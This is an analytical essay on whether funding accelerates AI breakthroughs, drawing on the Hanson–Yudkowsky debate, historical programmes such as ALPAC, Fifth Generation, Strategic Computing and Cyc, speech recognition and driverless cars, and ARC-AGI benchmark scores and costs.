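If most of the gain came from a few ideas, did money make those ideas arrive sooner? Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision all made the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. This helped for a while, but those systems then lost to general methods of search and learning that could use much more computing. Sutton thinks researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, when it grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

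AlexNet fits this argument well, since a method from 1989 began to beat others once there was enough data and chips were fast enough. Reasoning models fit it too. Computing power also helps laboratories recognise ideas that work only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if there is enough computing power to use them.

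Several groups often reach similar ideas at about the same time, as one would expect if conditions mattered more than individual genius. "Attention Is All You Need" names three other designs that tried to avoid reading text one word at a time, including DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S, both built on convolution. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published reasoning models in the same month. When rivals are this close, losing one group would probably delay an idea by only a year or two. But groups may converge simply because they read the same papers, whatever their chips cost.

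The transformer is the best evidence against Sutton's argument as an account of timing. Training the smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. AlexNet's two graphics cards, each with a top speed of about 1.6 trillion operations a second, could in principle have done that in twelve days, ignoring their small memories. So the chips of 2012 were nearly good enough. But the transformer also used several recent ideas. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) dates the earlier forms of attention to 2015. Residual connections and layer normalisation, two techniques that help train deep networks, date from 2015 and 2016. The lack of these ideas, rather than the price of chips, probably delayed the transformer.

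Finding the transformer cost more than its final training run, because the team also tried "countless model variants" and Google paid eight researchers to do it. The total was still tiny beside today's budgets, whereas using the transformer to the full cost a fortune. Sutton writes that in speech recognition, computing became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". His history explains why such methods work, but it doesn't show when someone will find the next one.

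### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy progress

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the size of such ideas in 2008, and again in a live debate in 2011. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own design. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. He thought powerful insights were rare and that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

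*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate for predictions that later events could test. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated AI from human level. He also guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson expected thousands of small insights, along with a few large ones. The review sides with Hanson on computing power, a judgment that is hard to dispute. It also somewhat favors his view on small insights, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3.

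The later Gundlach results fit Yudkowsky's view better on that last point, since one design change accounts for most of the measured gain in training efficiency. They don't support the sudden leap he expected, because the benefit of that design arrived gradually as budgets grew. Hanson had allowed for a few large insights among many small ones, so the two positions are closer on this than they sounded in the debate.

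Hanson also relies on citations in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he says that progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by how often researchers cite each paper. But citations measure how many people used an idea, which is a poor guide to how much computing it saved. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* has a more useful measure, the number of years of past progress that an advance delivers at once. The transformer was worth about two years by Ho's estimates. Gundlach's team estimates a 77-fold gain for 2017 budgets, which would be worth a little over four years at the rate of progress Ho found. That is a substantial lump, but much too small for one project to overtake the rest of the world.

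### How the choice of dates and cases changes the answer

How long an idea took to become a working system depends mostly on what counts as stating the idea, which makes it hard to derive a hazard rate from this history. The idea of scaling laws, for example, could be dated to 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, predicted how well a classifier would perform without training it on all the data. A couple of years later, Müller, Finke and colleagues, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, used a supercomputer to test what they called universal scaling laws. Someone stricter might start in 2017, when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured how the errors of deep networks fell with more data.

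| Advance | Loose date for the idea | Strict date for the idea | Working system | Wait in years, loose and strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image recognition | 1989: convolutional network reads digits | 2011: such networks win contests on graphics chips | 2012 | 23 and 1 |
| Transformer | 2015: attention added to recurrent networks | 2017: attention alone | 2017 | 2 and 0 |
| Scaling laws | 1993: performance predicted from partial training | 2017: measured for deep networks | 2020 | 27 and 3 |
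| Human preferences | 1952: statistical model of paired comparisons | 2017: reward learned from comparisons | 2022 | 70 and 5 |
| Reasoning models | 1992: basic method of reinforcing successful outputs | 2022: language model trained on its own successful reasoning | 2024 | 32 and 2 |

The loose dates give five successes in 154 years of waiting, or about a 3 per cent chance per year. The strict dates give five in 11 years, or about 37 per cent. Both columns are defensible, so the figure depends more on who chooses the dates than on AI. Daniel's question about the invoices is how long it takes to have an idea once people know they need one. Neither column quite measures that, and the date when people first recognised a problem is even harder to settle.

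Choosing only successes makes the waits look shorter still. Suppose five other ideas, just as promising at the start, had each produced nothing after twenty years. Adding those hundred years to the strict column would lower the yearly chance from 37 per cent to about 4. The same bias affects estimates of algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats researcher Katja Grace's warning that her figures for chess, Go and other problems were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast. Ho and colleagues describe a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that only 30 to 43 per cent had improved faster than hardware on moderately large problems, while many had stagnated.

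The same objection applies to the argument that laboratories have always changed method in time, because its examples are usually advances like these five. A fairer sample would start with a list of problems that researchers published at some past date and follow each one to the present, including those on which well-funded programmes stalled.

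## Well-funded AI programmes that stalled, and why

We consider four AI programmes that had money and capable people but did not reach their main goals. The American government paid for machine translation research from the mid-1950s. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and a year later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense, in 1984. For each programme, we ask what stopped it and whether a larger budget would have made a difference.

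### Machine translation before 1966

Early machine translation projects aimed to turn Russian scientific papers into English without human help. Most programs looked up each word in a dictionary and applied rules about endings and word order. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed that this worked on simple, hand-picked sentences about topics such as crude oil and dynamite. Government agencies then spent about $20 million over ten years, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, the agencies' advisory committee.

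ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One translated the Russian word for onion as "onion/bow", because the word means both. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and a third turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee noted that the 1954 samples were easier to read than these translations. In a test on physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 21 per cent slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

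Editors could correct machine translations, but using the machine then saved very little. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and waited an average of 109 days per document. A government service that used part-time human translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words and did better work. ALPAC also found that there were more translators than jobs, so its case against machine translation was partly economic.

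The technical obstacle was getting a machine to handle meaning, and the field was missing the idea it needed to do so. Victor Yngve of MIT, who was working on the problem, had argued in a 1964 paper that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. He told the committee that the field lacked basic knowledge needed for fully automatic translation, and that "it is anybody's guess how soon this knowledge can be obtained".

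ALPAC wanted the government to support the study of language as a science, and its chairman put the cost at $2.5–3 million a year. By 1967, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects (Nelson, 1967). Most funded research on computers and language had been on full-scale machine translation, according to Hutchins (1996), so the loss of confidence in it affected nearly the whole field.

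The approach to machine translation that eventually worked began at IBM in the late 1980s. Researchers there used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate how likely each word in one language was to translate each word in the other. Neural networks later replaced these word tables. More money in 1966 could have bought enough text to start this work, but only someone who already had the idea would have thought of buying it. The Air Force paid $4.10 to type 1,000 Russian words into its system, so at that price 100 million words in each of two languages would have cost about $820,000. The computers of 1966 were far too slow to make full use of so much text, but researchers could have made a start. More money for the existing systems would mostly have bought bigger dictionaries.

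### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry hoped the Fifth Generation Computer Project would produce computers that could reason, translate and work out what their users wanted. The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

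Its engineers chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps, and the machine searches for a proof. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the machine can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Many branches of the search can run at once, so the project built computers with many processors.

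The project built working parallel computers, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by the Information Processing Society of Japan. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics were attacking it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals", in a New York Times caption reproduced by San José State University. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply that the purpose was basic research for the world's benefit, so poor commercial results are no failure. That answers the complaint about sales, but not the computers' inability to hold a conversation.

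Faster proofs did little to help computers understand photographs or ordinary Japanese sentences, because these don't come as sets of rules and somebody had to supply the rules first. Spending made inference much faster but seems to have done almost nothing to improve understanding. A larger budget would have bought more processors. The engineers were right that AI would need massively parallel hardware, but the programs that eventually made good use of it learned from data.

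### Strategic Computing

DARPA's programme was partly a reply to Japan's. It cost an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. DARPA planned to use better chips to build faster parallel computers, which would run better AI software for three military applications: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Its annual AI budget rose from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer saw a risk of having more money than scientists.

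The most important piece of software was to be a general-purpose expert system. An expert system applies rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists to new cases. One already in use, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for customers and saved its owner about $40 million a year. But each new subject needed months of new interviews, so DARPA wanted an empty shell into which anyone could load the knowledge of any field. The plan called for a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second, when existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

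Two Californian companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, won contracts to build the shell, and both failed. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, argued that they failed because expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow subjects, not to a general principle that could be built into a shell. Roland and Shiman agree that the task was "impossible at current levels of experience and understanding".

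Strategic Computing also came close to a controlled experiment on how much AI progress responds to added resources. The same sponsor gave faster computers to several branches of AI over the same ten years. Speech recognition and language understanding improved greatly and met or beat their targets. Roland and Shiman write that vision benefited least from the extra computing power. The machines could handle the incoming data, but nobody had algorithms that could interpret it well enough.

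Bad management is a rival explanation. Roland and Shiman count at least eight management schemes in ten years. Contracts for the driverless vehicle began before contracts for the research it depended on. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable, found their answers too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent". These problems did not help the programme, but speech research did well under much the same management.

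Vision may have needed far more computing than DARPA could supply. The agency estimated that the vehicle needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when suitable computers managed 30 to 40 million. Yann LeCun's convolutional network appeared in 1989, halfway through the programme, so researchers had the core of the later solution. Training AlexNet, a later convolutional network, took at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, based on the top speed of its two graphics cards. If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1983 computer would have needed up to about 1,400 years. The trillion-operation-a-second machine DARPA hoped to have by 1996 would have needed less than three weeks.

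No budget would have been enough to train AlexNet in 1985, even if DARPA had had the design. From the late 1990s a very rich sponsor could probably have trained it, given enough labelled photographs, but nobody tried for another fifteen years. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book on DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, Gwern thinks it was too early for many of the programme's goals. That seems right for vision in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain the delay after the hardware was ready.

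DARPA's billion dollars did help make massively parallel computers practical, and a logistics planner called DART is said to have repaid all the programme's AI spending during the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why Cyc's rules did not add up to common sense

Lenat's early programs made promising discoveries in mathematics and then stalled. He decided that they lacked the background knowledge that people take for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat", which are too obvious to appear in an encyclopaedia. Lenat planned for his staff to type in about a million of these statements, after which Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest for itself, starting in the mid-1990s.

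Lenat had a good argument for entering knowledge by hand. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader takes "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program can't make this distinction without some knowledge of police and demonstrators, and it can't get that knowledge by reading until it can interpret such sentences. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions, and he saw no way to start except to enter the first batch of knowledge by hand.

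The first difficulty was that the statements had exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but in the dark you can see neither, and during heart surgery you can see the heart. Lenat's team first gave each statement a numerical certainty. Soon dozens of people were inventing numbers like 0.99982, and differences in the fourth decimal place determined which rule applied. The team then treated most statements as true by default and sorted them into contexts, such as a wedding, an office or driving a car. When two rules conflicted, the program compared the arguments for each, sometimes using another hand-entered statement about which rule was less likely to hold.

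This made Cyc more consistent, but it left the hardest judgement to the people entering the rules. Suppose the lights fail at a wedding. Cyc's rules about weddings assume that people can see, and its rules about darkness assume they can't, so someone must already have specified how to combine the two. A million rules form about 500 billion pairs. Very few ever clash, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

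People manage without such a list because they notice how a new situation resembles several old ones. Cyc's logic had no general measure of resemblance. A rule either applied or it didn't, and someone had to write another rule for each exception. A neural network gets a rough measure of resemblance from training, because the same weights handle every example and a change made for one case also alters the answers for similar ones. This causes errors, but it also lets the network make a reasonable guess about a case nobody has described.

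More rules also made it harder to find the useful ones. If ten rules can apply at each step of an argument, a six-step argument has a million possible paths. Lenat's team wanted Cyc to be fast and wanted a richer language for writing its rules, so they gave up any guarantee that it would find every conclusion that followed from those rules.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By 2017 his team had put in about 2,000 person-years, which matched his higher estimate, and had written some 24 million rules, nearly fifty times that estimate. An obituary of Cyc on the website Neon Vagabond puts the final cost at $200 million. Cyc never reached the promised point of learning by itself, and there is little reason to think that another $200 million would have got it there.

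Writing rules for Cyc looked like data entry because many people could share the work and a manager could count the rules each week. But the count measured effort, and nobody had a figure for how much better Cyc learned from a page of text after each doubling of its rules. Lenat himself sensibly called the exact number of statements a "red herring", since one general rule can replace a million specific ones, but this left him with no clear way of telling when Cyc knew enough to start learning. Typing more rules didn't supply the missing idea, which was how to turn stored rules into learning. Lenat wrote that he began with little chance of success and saw no alternative.

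Cyc did find some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisation chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, takes Cyc to show that logic alone is not enough. Others think Lenat's goal still matters. Gary Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, calls the lack of a general, checkable source of knowledge a critical deficiency. They may be right, particularly where someone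 needs to check an answer. But language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now handle the sentence about the police without a hand-written rule.

### Speech recognition, where the money worked

DARPA funded speech recognition less patiently than people often suggest. It withdrew all its support in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT had found that speech sounds were much easier to analyse than people had believed, and DARPA resumed funding. Under its Strategic Computing programme, DARPA aimed to recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. Systems that could do this were running by the end of the programme.

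The successful method treats recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound *S*, the program looks for the words *W* that maximise

*P*(*S* | *W*) × *P*(*W*).

The first factor is the chance that someone saying those words would produce that sound. Researchers estimated it from recordings with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The second factor is the chance that anyone would say those words, which a program can estimate by counting short word sequences in text. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the first factor can't distinguish them. But if "turn right" appears 400 times in the text and "turn write" appears once, the second factor is much higher for "turn right", so the program chooses it.

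Once researchers had this method, they could spend money on improving its results. More recordings improve the first factor, more text improves the second, and faster computers can compare more candidates.

Shared tests helped show that statistical speech recognition worked. From the late 1980s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) scored DARPA's contractors on the same recordings, which the contractors had not heard before. A group with a theory of phonetics could no longer choose its own examples, and statistical systems kept scoring best. As error rates fell, the organisers moved from short commands to harder material such as newspaper text and telephone calls. IBM researchers had been working on statistical recognition since the early 1970s, so the tests didn't produce the idea, but they probably sped up its adoption. The statistical systems improved more slowly in the 2000s, until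 deep learning replaced many of their components.

DARPA's withdrawal in 1976 also shows how a sponsor applying the four tests could leave a field too early. DARPA was sensible and saw that the field was stuck, but it left about two years before the outlook changed.

### Driverless cars

In May 1985 DARPA's eight-wheeled driverless vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. Carnegie Mellon researchers running a smaller vehicle in a Pittsburgh park marked the edges of the path with masking tape because the vehicle sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads.

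DARPA cancelled its vehicle, but research on self-driving continued. In 2004 the agency offered a prize for crossing 142 miles of desert, and no entrant got as far as eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said the public would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of the project, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. For much of that decade, the technology kept seeming a few years away. Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, and in its own studies its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

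The first part of the delay was mainly a wait for better computer vision, which deep learning provided after 2012. Most of the remaining delay came from the difficulty of making the cars reliable. A car that can handle 99.9 per cent of situations makes for an impressive demonstration but would be dangerous as a taxi. In February 2024 Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo issued another recall in late 2025 after reports that its cars had passed stopped school buses. Engineers know how to fix faults like these but have to find them first.

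Proving that a self-driving car is safe also takes a great deal of driving. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 80 million miles. A fleet that was just as dangerous would have about a 5 per cent chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A self-driving fleet must therefore drive about that far without killing anyone before its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it is safer than human drivers. A thousand cars covering 100,000 miles a year each would need nearly two and a half years. Ten thousand cars would need only three months, but it would be reckless to put that many unproven cars on the road to save time.

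Driverless cars were largely an engineering problem after about 2012, but solving it still took most of a decade and many billions of dollars. Money alone did not secure success. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Learning methods kept improving over the same years, so some of the progress may have come from new ideas. Even so, the case suggests that engineering gaps can take a long time to close, particularly where mistakes can kill people.

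### How far the comparison with today holds

These programmes are a biased sample because people remember them for failing so publicly. The goals in DARPA's 1983 plan are a better sample because they were set before anyone knew which would succeed. The last three dates below are generous, and the final one counts the general-purpose chatbots of 2022 as expert systems for any subject.

| Goal in the 1983 plan | Result by 1993 | When a broadly capable system appeared | Wait in years |
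|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising continuous speech | Target met | 1993 | 10 |
| Answering questions in plain English | Target met | 1993 | 10 |
| General-purpose vision | Missed | 2012 | 29 |
| A vehicle that drives itself | Cancelled | 2020 | 37 |
| An expert system for any subject | Missed | 2022 | 39 |

That makes five successes in 125 years of waiting, or a chance of about 4 per cent a year. This is much closer to the 3 per cent estimated for famous successes using loose dates than to the 37 per cent using strict ones. The sample is even smaller than it looks, because the last three goals all depended on deep learning. If deep learning had worked twenty years earlier, the whole bottom half of the table would have been different. The figure suggests that waits can be long, but it is a poor basis for an exact hazard rate.

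The four programmes also had tiny budgets by present standards, costing about $1.6 billion in total before adjusting for inflation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend that much on capital projects about every twenty hours in 2026, and the inflation-adjusted equivalent about every two days. If more spending makes finding an idea even slightly more likely, past waits for ideas are too pessimistic a guide to future ones.

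How much too pessimistic that is depends on what the money buys. In the old programmes, most of it went into developing a method the sponsor had already chosen. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support. Most of today's spending also goes into the current paradigm, but data centres can run a new learning method soon after someone thinks of it. By contrast, the Fifth Generation machines were built for logic programming, and most of Cyc's rules were useful only within Cyc.

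The lack of computing power weakens the comparison more than the small budgets do. It clearly limited vision research in the 1980s and may have indirectly affected the other programmes. Lenat chose hand-written rules when no computer could have learned from a large part of the world's text. He might have chosen differently if he could have watched a network improve as it read more. Today's researchers can try many more ideas at a useful scale, so a promising one is less likely to sit unused for twenty years, though this would not help if nobody has had the idea they need.

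The last difference is revenue. ALPAC could do great damage to machine translation because the field depended on a few government agencies, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of more than $100 billion a year from customers. That makes a sudden collapse of funding less likely. Revenue is weaker evidence about whether the remaining obstacles can be overcome, because expert systems also made money, from customers who paid for the narrow jobs the method could already do. XCON produced savings, and the US Commerce Department put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994, several years after the attempt to build a general expert system had failed.

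Today's products do a far wider range of jobs than XCON did, which is a point in Ruth's favour. To find out whether the range is still growing, a sponsor needs error rates on material the builders have never seen, measured again each time the budget rises. The speech researchers had this data, but Lenat didn't.

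## What ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 showed about computing power spent at answer time

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come closer than most other tests to the record Lenat lacked. Their puzzles are new to the solver, their makers keep some of them secret, and since late 2024 published scores have often included the cost per puzzle.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and a test grid without its partner. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then draw the missing grid exactly, in at most two attempts. In a made-up example, the first grids show blue shapes on black. In the second grids, shapes with one hole turn red, shapes with two holes turn green, and solid shapes stay blue. Most people would spot this rule quickly. Blind guessing is hopeless, because even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion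 ways. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes no language or factual knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, say the puzzles assume only notions that children usually have by age four, such as objects and small numbers.

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. He argued that a system's skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new one, because enough training data can make a system very good at almost any fixed task. He defined AGI as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it for. This definition is based on how a system learns rather than the range of work it can do.

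GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest that offered a large reward for open code that could score 85 per cent on a modest computer. They thought that larger models alone would not reach that score and that the field needed new ideas. They had a good case at the time, since scores had risen only five points in four years while training budgets grew fast.

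### Sampling many programs

A solver that writes its proposed rule for an ARC puzzle as a program can check the rule by running the program on the puzzle's example pairs. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, repair some of the faulty ones, and answer with programs that reproduced the examples. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* puts the score at about 50 per cent, roughly ten times what GPT-4o scored by answering directly. Until the score levelled off, each doubling of the number of programs raised it by about the same amount, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

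The checker can accept a wrong program. If none of the example shapes had two holes, a program that turned every shape with a hole red would pass the check and then fail on the test grid. Search was also an old method by then. Chollet notes that brute-force search over simple programs, with no language model, had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier.

### Long chains of reasoning and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it doesn't publish but has to send to companies' servers. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 per cent at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5 per cent at about $4,560 a puzzle. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. The dollar figures for o3 depend on the price list used, and under an earlier list the 6-sample setting cost about $200 a puzzle. It is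 more certain that the 1,024-sample setting used about 172 times as much computing as the 6-sample one.

The 172-fold increase in computing power, a little over seven doublings, roughly halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. Each doubling therefore removed, on average, about 9 per cent of the remaining errors. At that rate, another 172-fold increase would have cost about $780,000 a puzzle and left 6 per cent of puzzles unsolved.

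OpenAI had not published o3's method, but Chollet speculated that the model searches through chains of reasoning much as Greenblatt's system searched through programs, with a second model judging which chains look promising. He was more confident that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". That claim is too strong, because Greenblatt's system got about half the puzzles right using GPT-4o with enough samples and a checker. By then, a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could also score 81 per cent on the private puzzles. Unlike those entries, o3 was a general-purpose model, although OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles.

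The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power per answer and had not been trained directly on the puzzles. It scored 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set launched that March, it scored 2.9 per cent at $2.52 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its rules interact, run over several steps or depend on symbols defined within each puzzle. In the puzzle about holes, for example, a small key in the corner might show which colour goes with which number of holes, and the key might differ from grid to grid. People can still solve these puzzles, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two members of the public had solved without training. At its highest setting, o3 often returned no answer, and its slowest answers were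 more often wrong, partly because hard puzzles take longer.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Contest entrants could not spend even $3 a puzzle, let alone $26. Their programs had to run on one small computer without an internet connection, and the best ones used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on a puzzle. A team called the ARChitects used this method to win in 2024, scoring 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, won in 2025 with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 a puzzle.

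*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes the released NVARC system, which uses a model with about 4 billion parameters. For each puzzle, the program makes 128 variants of the examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. These changes preserve the underlying rule, so a few example pairs provide plenty of training data. The program trains a small set of extra weights on the variants. It then presents the test grid in 16 views and has the model build answers cell by cell, dropping any partial answer whose probability falls below 0.2. It converts the complete answers back to the original view, scores each one by the probability the model gives it in eight further views, and submits the best two. Each puzzle takes between 9 and 23 minutes on one chip.

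Much of the work was done in advance. NVARC's makers first trained the model on 3.26 million examples from more than 100,000 puzzles, about 90 per cent of them machine-made. The ARChitects, who came second in 2025, made their search about 4.7 times faster, which let them consider less likely answers within the time limit.

Test-time training does part of what Daniel says nobody can do with the invoices, since it turns a handful of examples into a skill by changing the weights. But the system starts each puzzle with a fresh set of extra weights, so it never has to do the harder part of what he described, which is to keep what it learned and combine it with the last thousand lessons.

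### Refinement loops

A refinement loop repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it against feedback and improves it. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system in which a language model writes candidate rules, the system scores them on the puzzle's examples, and the model revises the most promising. He first had the model write the rules in Python. In 2025 he switched to plain English and scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

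Later that year Poetiq, a start-up, built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 alone, at $0.81 a puzzle, and 54 per cent with the loop, at about $31. Spending 38 times as much removed a third of the errors. That is about 7 per cent of the remaining errors for each doubling of spending, close to the figure for o3.

A better model brought a larger gain. Within weeks Poetiq swapped in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reported 75 per cent on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The earlier score came from a different set of puzzles, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the price per puzzle fell by about three-quarters. Commercial models then outscored the outside refinement loops. Imbue (2026), an AI company, gives the best model score as 54.2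 per cent at the start of 2026 and 84.6 per cent by late February. ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. Companies may have built refinement loops into their own products, as Chollet and his colleagues had expected, but they have not published enough to confirm it.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
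| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0 | not published |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | ARC-AGI-1 | 5 | not published |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7 | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5 | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | Released o3, medium setting | ARC-AGI-2 | 2.9 | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24 | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's loop with Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54 | $31 |
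| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8 | not published |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25 | at most about $0.42 |

### Very small models

Some entrants instead looked for ideas that needed very little computing power. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. TRM stores a draft answer and a kind of scratchpad, both as lists of numbers. The network updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 had scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, although it was tested on different puzzles.

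CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights, with no training before it is given a puzzle. It then searches for the shortest description from which it can rebuild the puzzle's grids. A short description tends to capture the puzzle's rule, because a rule such as "the number of holes sets the colour" takes less space than a list of every coloured cell. The same description is then used to fill in the missing grid. CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, and solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

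Others soon improved on these results. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with an ordinary image network trained only on ARC data. The 67 cents in the title of Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* covered the whole run. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, at $0.000035 each.

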